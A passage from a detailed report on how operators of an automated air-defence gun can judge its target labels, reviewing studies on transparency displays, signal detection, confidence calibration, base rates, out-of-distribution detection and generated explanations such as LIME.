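A new display can raise the hit rate just by making people more likely to accept any output, correct or not. To detect this, researchers compare the hit rate with the false acceptance rate, the share of incorrect outputs that a person accepts (100% minus the correct rejection rate).

Signal detection theory combines the hit rate and the false acceptance rate. In this theory, each label looks more or less right to the operator, who accepts any label that looks better than some private threshold. Correct labels look better on average than incorrect ones, but the two groups overlap. If the operator lowers the threshold, hits and false acceptances both go up. Hits can rise without a rise in false acceptances only if the two groups move further apart, which means that the operator has become better at telling correct labels from incorrect ones.

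If the impressions in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, the distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. An operator who cannot tell correct labels from incorrect ones accepts the same share of each and has a d′ of 0, however large that share is. The depot operator who accepted 86 of 90 correct labels and 7 of 10 incorrect ones has a d′ of about 1.2.

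In an invented example, operators using display A accept 90% of correct labels and 40% of incorrect ones. The z values are 1.28 and −0.25, so d′ is about 1.53. Operators using display B accept 95% and 55%. The z values are 1.645 and 0.126, so d′ is about 1.52. Operators accept more labels with display B, but they are no better at telling correct labels from incorrect ones.

The ordinary accuracy score would hide this. Suppose that the gun produces 200 labels, of which 180 are right:

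| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted (of 180) | 162 | 171 |
| Incorrect labels accepted (of 20) | 8 | 11 |
| Right decisions overall | 87% | 90% |

A ministry that compared overall accuracy would buy display B, but the gun would then fire on three more wrong objects than with display A. If the ministry preferred that balance, it could get about the same result from display A by telling operators to object less often.

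### Experiments in which reasons helped

The best-known test of the model is *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), in which participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, planning software recommended plan A and offered plan B as second best. In three missions out of eight, plan B was the right choice because of information the software lacked, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent, which participants received separately.

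Each participant worked through eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed only the plans. The second added reasons, in a text box and in a round chart whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and sensor coverage. The third added information about uncertainty, by making a wedge or a vehicle icon partly transparent and including a line such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

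According to Bhaskara, people accepted correct recommendations 76% of the time when they saw only the plans, 87% when they also saw reasons, and 89% when they saw uncertainty as well. The rate at which they rejected incorrect recommendations rose more, from 55% to 67% and then 81%. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time.

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues gave participants more to do at once. Sixty people supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while they watched camera feeds for threats and answered questions from headquarters. A program recommended a change of route 18 times, and six of the recommendations were wrong. Participants could work out which ones from headquarters' messages if they paid attention. One group of 20 read only that the program recommended a change. A second group also read the reason, such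 as dense fog on the current route. A third group read the recommendation, the reason and how many hours old the information behind it was, such as the fog report.

Participants who saw no reasons accepted an average of 3.25 of the six wrong recommendations, while those who saw reasons accepted 1.14. Eight participants accepted all six, and six of those eight had seen no reasons. The average rose to 2.65 in the group that also saw the age of the report.

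The acceptance rates from both experiments give only approximate values of d′ because they are group averages. These values are not comparable between the experiments, since the errors in one may have been easier to spot.

| Display | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues: plans only | 76% | 45% | 0.8 |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 33% | 1.6 |
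| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 19% | 2.1 |
| Wright and colleagues: recommendation only | 93% | 54% | 1.4 |
| Recommendation and reason | 91% | 19% | 2.2 |
| Recommendation, reason and age of report | 94% | 44% | 1.7 |

In both experiments, reasons improved people's judgement and did not just make them agree. When given reasons, Wright and colleagues' participants accepted slightly less of the correct advice and far less of the wrong advice. They also gave the program their lowest trust ratings in the condition where they used it best, which is consistent with Chen and colleagues' warning about trust.

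In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, hits rose by two points and correct rejections by 14 when the display included uncertainty information. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019), a later Army review, describes the effect on performance as minimal, which is true of the hits but not of the correct rejections.

A follow-up by Stowers and colleagues kept the errors in three of the eight missions but redesigned the screen. The new screen showed both plans on the same scales for direct comparison and marked uncertain values with a hollow circle. Yellow text beside the circle gave the cause of the uncertainty and the assumption the software had made to deal with it, for instance that a search would end quickly. Cha and colleagues report that people performed best with this display, the fullest of those tested. Bhaskara, working from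 an early report of the experiment, notes that participants also gave it the lowest usability scores, although that report did not say whether the difference was significant.

### When more information did not help

Wright and colleagues think that showing operators the age of a report led to worse decisions because the information was ambiguous. They suggest that people who were unsure whether a four-hour-old report of fog still held deferred to the program. The experiment does not prove this explanation, but the group that saw the age of reports accepted more advice, both correct and incorrect, and was worse at telling the two apart (a lower d′).

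In their second experiment, Wright and colleagues gave participants information about the suggested route as well as the current one. Reasons then had little effect on how often people accepted wrong advice, though the age of the report still seemed to encourage them to accept it. Reasons may have mattered so much in the first experiment because participants had so little other information. If so, showing the live flight schedule might help the depot as much as any explanation of the gun's reasoning.

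Adding predictions to a display can also make people perform worse. Bhaskara describes an earlier experiment by Wright and colleagues in which people guided a simulated team of soldiers and a robot along a route. They used the least fuel when the display showed routes with reasons, more when it also showed how each choice would affect total fuel use, and the most when it showed only the routes.

The evidence on situation awareness comes mainly from a simulated robot that travels with an infantry squad. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, showed each of 45 students one of three displays and questioned them as the robot moved. The first display showed the robot's current state. The second added the hazards and advantages around it, and the third added projections and uncertainty. No two groups differed significantly on any single question.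 On one of the trust questionnaires, only the group with the second display trusted the robot more at the end than at the start. With 15 people per group, the experiment could have missed a useful effect.

Selkowitz and colleagues then simplified the screen to a few icons and separated predictions from uncertainty. Solid red squares marked resources the robot predicted it would lose, and half-transparent squares marked resources it might lose. People answered questions about the robot's reasons and future state best when they saw its goal, main reason and predicted losses. When the display also included uncertainty, their scores no longer differed significantly from those with the simpler displays. The fullest screen therefore had no demonstrated advantage, though this doesn't show that adding uncertainty did harm.

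Cha and colleagues attribute the difference to how much time people have. In their view, information about uncertainty helps someone planning the defence of a base, who has time to consider alternatives, while a soldier beside the robot needs to understand its status at a glance. The depot operator has about as little time as the soldier. But Selkowitz and colleagues measured awareness and trust and did not ask anyone to accept or reject a decision, so their result is weak evidence for removing the line about uncertainty from a screen meant mainly to help people reject wrong targets.

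A commander should worry most about the pattern in other experiments, where more information raised people's trust or hit rate but did not make them better overall at rejecting what they should have rejected. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* tested an aid that was right 87% of the time. An explanation raised average trust from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale, but people followed the aid in 71% of the cases where it was wrong, and the explanation did not change this. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, a fuller display raised the hit rate from 88% to 94% but had no overall effect on correct rejections. A gun crew with such a display would wrongly hold fire on fewer drones but shoot at just as many helicopters.

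Across the literature, these displays still help on average. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, cite a meta-analysis that found a large benefit to accuracy, a medium benefit to speed and greater reliance on the automation. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* likewise reports a higher hit rate and better discrimination. However, the benefit does not grow steadily with the amount of information on the screen. Bhaskara found that the fullest display was often not the best, and *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, reaches much the same conclusion from earlier work. It would be reasonable to start the depot screen with the plan and the main reasons, and to add further lines only if they improve performance in a trial that counts correct rejections.

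### Who benefits, and who should choose

An average can also hide large differences between operators. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) gave people automated advice on which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission, with no, medium or high transparency about how the aid had reached it. More transparency helped people use the advice more accurately if they had higher attention control capacity, which is roughly the ability to stay focused on what matters and ignore the rest, but it did not help people with lower capacity.

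The study compared different people and did not test the same person when fresh and when tired. It is therefore only a reasonable guess that an operator would benefit less from the display at the end of a night shift than in the afternoon trial. The depot could at least test its display on the intended users at the hours they will use it.

If people differ, each operator could be allowed to choose how much to see. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two studies with a similar vehicle task. Participants asked for the fuller, high-transparency display on 41% of missions, and more often on missions they found difficult. Having the choice did not make them more accurate than a fixed display. A fixed high-transparency display shortened decision times but did not improve accuracy in these studies either, although the team's pooled results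 from this and earlier work do show a benefit.

People asked for more information when a decision felt hard, but higher stakes did not make them ask for more. This matters for the depot because a wrong label can make a decision feel easy, so an operator might never open the panel that would have revealed the missing helicopter. Designers should therefore always display the few reasons that bear on a catastrophic error and let the operator choose whether to view the rest.

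Pharmer and colleagues gave the explanation before the task. Participants steered a ship to avoid collisions, using an aid that recommended turning left or right. In an earlier version of the experiment, people had followed the aid 71% of the time, although it was right 87% of the time. They often rejected recommendations that broke the navigation rule that a ship should turn right and pass behind the other vessel. For the new version, the researchers built the rule into the aid's calculations and told the 72 participants that they had done so. People followed the aid more and kept a safer distance.

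This is weaker evidence for explanation than it first appears. The researchers compared two separate experiments, and the aid's formula had changed along with the instructions, so people may have liked the new advice better. The aid was also right on 28 of the 32 occasions that called for a turn, so agreeing with it more often would have improved the results even if nobody had become better at spotting the four errors. A second experiment added the aid's confidence to the screen and found no benefit. In both experiments, people's trust ratings were only weakly related to how often they followed the advice, which is another reason not to judge a display by a questionnaire.

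Even so, an explanation in advance has a practical attraction for the depot, because it takes up none of the forty seconds.

### Where the displayed reasons came from

The main limit of this research is that researchers had written a script or an explicit formula for every aid whose workings the sources describe. They therefore knew the aid's reasons and could display them accurately. Bhaskara notes that in Mercado and colleagues' experiment the supporting information was always correct, even when the recommendation was wrong. Wright and colleagues fixed the six wrong recommendations in advance and supplied the reasons themselves. Boyce and colleagues' robot followed a set path. Pharmer and colleagues' aid added up penalties for safety, efficiency and the navigation rule, and the researchers reversed its advice on four turns to create errors.

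A learned system offers no such guarantee. Its developers can display "size, speed and flight path fit 'drone'", but they cannot read that reason directly from the network. A separate method has to produce it, so an operator may carefully check a reason that had no part in the decision. The label may have depended instead on the cloud behind the object.

The usefulness of a displayed reason also depends on the type of error. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the software went wrong because it lacked a fact that the operator had. An accurate reason is very useful then, since it shows the operator which fact to check. The helicopter missing from the flight list is an error of this kind. A good display could help the operator catch it even though the gun is a black box, because ordinary software compares the object with the list, and the displayed line about the list is therefore true.

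But if the helicopter is on the list and the classifier still mistakes it for a drone, the reasons will tend to support the mistake, since they come from the same misreading of the picture. Cha and colleagues describe one study that came close to this situation. The simulated squad robot sometimes mistook soldiers crawling under an obstacle for soldiers taking cover from fire, and began evasive action. A fuller display, which showed what the robot had perceived and the logic that followed from it, did not improve people's performance, but the task was so easy that it may have hidden any difference. The errors did make people rate the robot as less reliable, even in periods when it made none.

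This suggests treating the lines of the depot screen differently. Engineers can guarantee the ones that come from a clock, a map or a flight list. The planned action at level 1 also reliably shows what the gun will do, if the screen takes it directly from the gun's control software. The label beside it may still be wrong. Predictions at level 3 can be wrong too, but staff can check a prediction of "8 times in 10" by counting how often the predicted result occurs. The line that explains the label is the hardest to verify and probably the most persuasive. A designer who cannot show that this explanation is accurate would do better to replace it with the camera picture, or at least to mark it clearly as a reconstruction.

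None of these experiments reproduced the depot's deadline either. Mercado and colleagues' participants had about two minutes for each plan. Wright and colleagues' simulation paused once the participant had acknowledged a recommendation and resumed only when they had decided. If they had not acknowledged it within 15 seconds, the convoy would have stayed on its original route, as if they had rejected the recommendation. The depot gun fires if the operator does nothing, even if they are still reading.

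## Confidence scores and warnings of unfamiliar conditions

A designer who cannot vouch for the reasons shown on the depot screen might instead put a number beside the label, such as "drone 87%". Some designers have proposed such percentages to increase trust, but Puscas doubts that they would help much. She asks whether 87% is enough to attack a target, what the remaining 13% means, and whether the screen should say "87% certainty" or "13% uncertainty". The answers depend on how the software produces the number and on what is flying near the depot that night.

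### Where the number comes from

A classifier computes a raw score for each label it knows. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores into shares that add up to 100%:

confidence in label *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Here *z*ₖ is the raw score for label *k*, and the sum runs over all the labels. Suppose an object gets a raw score of 3 for "drone", 1 for "helicopter" and −1.2 for "bird". Softmax turns these into 87%, 12% and 1%, and the screen shows the largest.

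In this case the remaining 13% is nearly all "helicopter". If the scores for "helicopter" and "bird" were swapped, the screen would show the same 87%, but a mistake would probably waste ammunition rather than kill a crew. A screen that read "drone 87%, helicopter 12%" would show the difference, and it would then matter less whether the screen used "certainty" or "uncertainty". The 13% does not include the chance that the object is something the classifier has no label for, because softmax divides the whole 100% among its labels.

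This calculation does not ensure that the label is right 87% of the time. Doubling all three raw scores would leave "drone" in first place but raise the confidence to 98%. Training can push scores up in this way because more extreme scores reduce the measured error even on recordings the network already labels correctly. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* that softmax scores therefore need not track accuracy, and that a classifier can be overconfident when it is wrong and underconfident when it is right.

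If the number were reliable, the commander could work out whether 87% is enough by comparing how bad the two possible mistakes would be. At 87%, the odds that the object is a drone are about 7 to 1, so firing is the better choice only if hitting a helicopter is less than about seven times as bad as letting a drone through. A commander who thinks it is 20 times as bad needs a confidence of at least 20/21, or about 95%. The law of armed conflict limits what the commander may weigh in this way. No formula can supply the ratio, but the commander can decide on it before the night begins.

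### Measuring calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. A classifier is calibrated if 87% of the labels it gives with 87% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other level. To measure this, analysts sort the labels from a test into bins by confidence. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of labels that were right. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more labels. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

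ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *n*) × | share right in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b* |

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of labels in bin *b* and *n* is the total. With invented figures for 1,000 labels from the depot gun:

| Confidence | Labels | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 70–90% | 200 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 700 | 97% | 92% | 5 points |

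The ECE is 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.7 × 5, or 6 percentage points. That may look acceptable even though the bottom row had 56 wrong labels, when its scores implied about 21.

Averaging can also hide a dangerous condition. If 200 of the 700 labels in the bottom row came from foggy nights and the rest from clear ones, 99% of the clear-night labels but only about 75% of the foggy-night labels could have been correct, and the row would look the same. Testers should therefore report calibration separately for each condition, as they should with failure rates.

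A perfectly calibrated score can still be useless. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, note that a system can be calibrated even if it gives every input the same score, equal to its average accuracy. If 90% of the gun's labels were right, a screen that showed "90%" beside every object would have an ECE of zero, but the operator would not know which labels to doubt.

### How common targets are in the area

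A score also depends on how many of the objects in the area are targets. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of targets and 95% of non-targets, and raises an alert whenever it labels an object as a target. Out of 10,000 objects:

| Share that are targets | Targets that cause an alert | Non-targets that cause an alert | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 of 5,000 | 250 of 5,000 | 95% |
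| 5% | 475 of 500 | 475 of 9,500 | 50% |
| 1% | 95 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 16% |

The classifier is equally good in all three rows. In the last row, non-targets are so numerous that even a 5% error rate produces five times as many false alerts as true ones. For 95% of alerts to be correct when only 1% of objects are targets, the classifier would have to raise a false alert for only about one non-target in 2,000, instead of one in 20.

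The same arithmetic applies to the 87%. Suppose the score was calibrated on test recordings in which half the objects were drones, but only one object in 100 near the depot is a drone. The odds of meeting a drone are then 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so an analyst has to divide the score's odds of 6.7 to 1 by 99, which leaves a chance of about 6% that the object is a drone. If one object in 20 is a drone, the chance is about 26%. This correction assumes that only the mix has changed and that drones and other objects look just as they did in the tests.

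The display must therefore show the estimated share of objects in the area of use that are targets, the source of that estimate, and the share of targets in the test recordings. Most operators would find a line such as "Tonight, about 16 in 100 alerts will be real drones" easier to use. Staff could base the estimate on flight records, bird counts and reports of earlier raids. They should not base it on the gun's own labels, because the classifier's errors would then affect the estimate.

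The share can also change within minutes. During the autumn migration, nearly every object over the depot may be a bird, but once a raid begins, half may be drones. The screen could show one figure for a quiet night and another for a raid, and let the commander choose between them when a warning arrives. A gun left on all season will spend most of its time in conditions like those in the bottom row of the table.

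### When clouds change the picture

Distribution shift can also change how objects look. Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 image networks on satellite and aerial pictures, both clean and with simulated cloud and other disturbances. On two sets of colour pictures, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was about 2 percentage points on clean images. At the third grade of cloud, it rose to 25 points for networks pretrained on ordinary photographs and 44 points for those pretrained on satellite or aerial images. The specialised networks were no better calibrated on clean pictures and were much more overconfident in cloud. At the heaviest grade of cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the networks remained overconfident.

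The usual repairs did not solve the problem. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number, which engineers choose so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of labelled recordings. Neither this nor averaging several networks made up for the damage from cloud. A third method roughly halved the ECE in severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Lehmann and colleagues also checked 152 papers on models of this kind, and none reported a measure of calibration. A defence ministry that buys a model because of its published accuracy may therefore have no evidence about whether its confidence scores are reliable.

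Other researchers report better results. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) compared older and newer image networks and found that the newer ones drifted only slightly towards overconfidence under distribution shift. On one new set of photographs, their ECE was lower than on the original set. This can happen when a network starts out underconfident, because its accuracy then falls towards its confidence scores. But Lehmann and colleagues also tested recent networks, so a recent design does not guarantee good calibration. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) found calibration errors above 55% in networks that were trained on photographs and then had to label sketches. Its correction often brought the error below 15%, but a commander still could not rely on the difference between a score of 87% and one of 95%.

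### What people do with a score

Even an accurate score is useful only if it leads to better decisions. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested this with 131 students, who each completed 200 missions. In each mission, an aid recommended one of two unmanned vehicles, and the student had up to 25 seconds to accept the advice or choose the other vehicle. The aid was right 75% of the time. For 67 of the students, the screen also described the aid as "somewhat" or "highly" confident, which they had learned in training meant 60% and 90%. The labels were accurate, and each appeared in 50 of every 100 missions.

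| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Students without confidence labels | 88% | 73% |
| Students with labels, all missions | 89% | 72% |
| Missions marked "somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% |
| Missions marked "highly confident" | 91% | 64% |

The labels did not significantly change overall accuracy, and d′ was almost the same with them (1.98) as without (1.99). They also had no overall effect on decision time, workload or trust. But when the aid was "highly confident", students decided faster and accepted more of its advice, both right and wrong. The labels changed how readily students agreed with the aid without making them better at telling good advice from bad. A fuller display of the aid's reasons did not change this pattern.

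One explanation is that the labels never gave students enough reason to reject the advice. Even "somewhat confident" advice was right 60% of the time, so a student with no other information should have accepted all of it. The label could help only by prompting students to look more closely at the rest of the screen. Students took longer when the label showed lower confidence, but they also rejected more of the aid's correct advice.

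In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had thirty instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, using a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence continually updated. Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

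*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* adds that the pilots who saw updates were less prone to automation bias. It attributes the difference between the pilots' results and its own to the aid's accuracy at each confidence level. In the pilots' experiment, the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% of the time when it was low, so pilots could do well by rejecting all low-confidence advice. Some reported doing this, although it meant they also rejected the low-confidence advice that was right.

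For the depot, this suggests tying each confidence label to a different action. If the commander has decided that the gun should fire only above 95%, the screen should change at 95%. A change from "highly" to "somewhat" confident is much less useful if the operator would accept the target either way.

The students also had only one task. Some experiments did find a benefit from graded alarms, which distinguish "potentially too high" from "too high", and participants in those experiments had a second task at the same time. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft suggest that people with less time to check advice may depend more on confidence information. If so, a busy depot operator might benefit more than the students did, but might also be more easily misled by a high score on a wrong label.

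Another approach is to warn operators when they trust the system too much or too little. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) used a similar vehicle task and told participants whose trust was inappropriate to take their time and check the display carefully. The feedback did not make their use of the advice more accurate, but a fuller transparency display in the same experiment did.

People can learn to correct for misleading confidence scores if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people use only an AI system's confidence score to judge whether its answer was right. They did this for 50 rounds and found out after each one whether they had judged correctly. Among those who saw overconfident scores, accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten, about the same as among people who saw the standard scores. Reversed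 scores, where higher confidence meant the answer was more likely to be wrong, were much harder to learn, and 44% of the people who saw them still did not use them well by the end.

Operators at the depot would rarely get such feedback when the gun holds fire, and a correction learned on clear nights may be wrong in fog. Li and Steyvers also made the scores unusually informative, so that an ideal observer could have been right 97% of the time. An instructor could still use the method in training by replaying labelled recordings with the gun's real scores, if the session covered clear nights and fog separately.

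### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If a confidence score is unreliable in unfamiliar conditions, the screen could warn the operator when those conditions arise. Many detectors try to recognise them using information from the classifier itself. Some treat low confidence as a sign that the input is new. Others use the features, which are the numbers the network computes from a picture just before it chooses a label. These detectors raise a warning if the new picture's features are more than a set distance from those of the training pictures.

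*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither measure shows whether an input is unfamiliar. A classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own labels apart. If it has learned to separate cars from trucks, it may confidently label a dog as a truck because the dog happens to share a feature that separates trucks from cars. Low confidence is also a poor sign that an input is unfamiliar, since a familiar object can be hard to label.

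In one test, Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. In 53.7% of random pairings, a distance-based detector ranked the dog as less familiar than a picture of a kind the network had trained on, when guessing would give 50%. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so the features it computed for them overlapped heavily. Li and colleagues found that larger networks, more training data and an extra "unseen" label did not remove the underlying problem.

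At the depot, a courier drone carrying blood to a hospital could cause this error. The classifier has learned which features distinguish drones from birds and helicopters, and the courier drone has all of them. The screen might show "drone 99%" with no warning, even though the training data included no courier drones.

Such detectors can still be useful when the whole picture changes, as at dusk or in snow. A warning is then a good reason to stop relying on the score, but the absence of a warning is weak evidence that conditions are familiar. Ordinary instruments can give some warnings more reliably. For example, a visibility sensor can detect fog without using the classifier, and the screen can then show the performance record's row for fog.

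Robotics researchers have built detectors that also look at what the machine is about to do. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a detector that raises an alarm only if the robot's observations are unusual and the actions it might take vary widely. It predicted 91% of failures. A version that raises the alarm when either sign is present is faster and more sensitive but gives more false alarms. The paper suggests using it where a failure could endanger people. This version would suit the depot, unless false alarms became so common that the operator started to ignore them.

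*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns from recordings of successful and failed runs, then predicts whether the robot's proposed action will lead to something that looks like a failure. On a weapon, a warning before the action is much more valuable than one after it. But the monitor needs examples of failure, and the depot has few recordings of the gun firing on a helicopter.

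### Systems that forecast their own competence

A forecast made before the mission could help the commander decide whether to use the weapon. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded this idea in its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme. According to DOT&E's *CAML* (2023), a summary from the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, the programme aimed to forecast for operators how well a learned system would perform under specific conditions, so that they could choose which machine to send and how much autonomy to allow it. Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software* reported that the first version of the software, from the defence company BAE Systems, could detect an environment the system had not trained for.

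*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, BAE, 2022) describes a test on a simulated self-driving car. A neural network estimated the distance to obstacles, and a second program learned which conditions, such as darkness, affected the network's performance. The developers generated 80,000 pictures with conditions that included rain, snow, dusk and night. The second program identified more than 95% of the conditions that affected performance. In 90% of trials, it also correctly predicted which of several internal patterns of activity the network would show. Its forecasts of performance scored 80% when they summarised a few combinations of conditions and 99% when they used all the detail available.

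These results are good, but they cover only simulated conditions, and Planer and Sierchio did not test whether operators made better decisions with the forecasts.

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) tested people's decisions in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*. They had 155 people guide a simulated robot past craters to a goal, either driving it themselves or letting it drive itself. Before some of the tasks, the robot's software ran 100 simulations of the route and displayed its confidence, from "very bad" to "very good". People lost the robot significantly less often when they saw this report, but their trust ratings did not rise significantly. They also abandoned more tasks, perhaps because the report indicated how hard the task was. A commander may likewise be right to abandon a mission when the software's confidence is low.

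But the robot's simulations contained the actual layout of each task, whereas a real forecast depends on a model of the world that may be wrong or out of date. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) therefore adds a check during the mission. The software predicts the range of positions the robot might reach next and compares this prediction with its actual position. It then calculates a surprise index, which is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one that occurred. The index ranges from near 1, when events match the prediction, to near 0, when they are very unexpected. If it falls below a threshold, the software runs its simulations again and updates the verdict on the screen.

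At the depot, this check could flag an object that stops and lands when the software had predicted a fast, level flight towards the tanks, but it would miss a helicopter that flew the way the software predicted a drone would fly.

A separate network can also learn to predict when a classifier will be wrong. Warmsley and colleagues trained one to output 1 for a correct label and 0 for an incorrect one, and compared it with the ordinary softmax score. Participants saw 50 pictures with each version and had five seconds to decide whether to supply the label themselves. If they did nothing, the classifier's label stood, much as the depot gun fires unless someone stops it. Both versions used classifiers that were right 80% of the time, but the version with the second network was better at signalling when it needed help. It raised trust by about 40% and team performance by about 5%. Each of the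 two rounds had only eight participants, and all the pictures were clear and showed familiar kinds of object, so the results may not hold in fog or for unfamiliar objects such as courier drones.

### Errors made with high confidence

The simplest way to use any of these scores is to make the gun hold fire when confidence is low. Figures from Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft give a rough idea of the benefit. In every 100 missions, their aid gave wrong advice 25 times, and students who saw confidence labels accepted about seven of those errors. If the system had withheld advice marked "somewhat confident", the students would have accepted only about two. However, it would also have withheld 30 of the 75 correct recommendations.

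Holding back labels with low scores works only if most errors have low scores. The errors that get through have high scores, and students rejected those least often. In the heaviest cloud that Lehmann and colleagues simulated, such a rule would have held back almost none of the labels, although only about 15% were right. A visibility sensor that switched off automatic fire in thick cloud would have held back all of them.

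## Explanations generated for a black box

A score such as "drone 99%" gives the operator nothing to check. If the screen reads "drone, because of the rotors", the operator can at least look for rotors in the camera picture. Nobody can read that reason from the network, so a separate method or the system itself has to generate it, and the generated explanation may not match the real cause of the classification.

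### How LIME explains one picture

The best-known method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It works on any classifier because it uses only the inputs and outputs. Suppose a network labels a photo of a cat on a sofa "cat", with a score of 90%. LIME then takes these steps:

1. Divide the photo into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. To keep the example small, assume there are only three, covering the cat's face, its tail and a cushion.
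2. Make many copies of the photo, and grey out a random selection of patches in each.
3. Run every copy through the network and record the score for "cat".
4. Fit a simple formula that adds a fixed number of points for each visible patch. Copies that resemble the original photo count for more in the fit.
5. List the points for each patch, or highlight the patches with the most.

With invented figures, some of the copies might score as follows:

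| Visible patches | Score for "cat" |
|---|---|
| Face, tail and cushion | 90% |
| Face and tail | 85% |
| Face and cushion | 75% |
| Tail and cushion | 30% |
| Cushion only | 15% |

Every row fits a formula that starts at 10 points and adds 60 for the face, 15 for the tail and 5 for the cushion, so the explanation is "mostly the face". If the cushion had been worth 60 points, the user would suspect that the network had learned to recognise sofas.

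In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the formula *g* that minimises

L(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*), where L = Σ πₓ(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

Here *f* is the network, *x* is the original photo, *z* is an altered copy and *z*′ is the list of patches visible in it. The weight πₓ(*z*) shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original. L is the formula's weighted squared error, and Ω(*g*) penalises complexity to keep the explanation short enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues ruled out formulas with more than a set number of patches.

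"Why Should I Trust You?" tests its explanation method on a photo that includes an acoustic guitar. Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" 32%, "acoustic guitar" 24% and "Labrador" 21%. The patches of the photo that led to "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have, so the mistake was at least reasonable.

The simple formula can also mislead. Suppose the cat network gives 90% if either the face or the tail is visible, and 10% if neither is. If all four combinations count equally, the best formula is 30 points plus 40 for the face and 40 for the tail. A user would conclude that hiding the face in the whole photo lowers the score by 40 points, when it stays at 90% because the tail is still visible. The formula also gives the whole photo an impossible 110%. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no simple formula may fit a complicated network, and suggest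 showing the user an estimate of how well the formula fits. A depot screen could leave the explanation out whenever the fit is poor.

Patches also cannot capture a property of the whole picture. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels any sepia photo "retro". Fog over the depot would cause the same problem. Because the copies are generated at random, two runs on one picture can produce different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's results, and Puscas notes that the method has sometimes proved unreliable.

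Even so, LIME can expose a bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained one to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photos in which every wolf, and no husky, stood in snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its results, two of them wrong. At first, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw the patches LIME had highlighted, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. But all the students had taken a course in machine learning, and they were judging a classifier without time pressure. Their position is similar to that of an engineer who inspects the gun before delivery, but not to that of the operator, who has forty seconds to judge one object.

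### Heat maps, contrasts and sentences

A heat map colours each part of a picture according to how much it contributed to the label. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) repeats an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which two heat maps of the same photo of a dog show the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the evidence for "transverse flute". The two maps look almost identical. Such a map shows which parts of the picture the network used, but not how it used them to reach a label. A bright patch over the object above the depot would fit "drone" and "helicopter" equally well. The map is useful mainly when the bright patch falls somewhere irrelevant, as it did on the snow.

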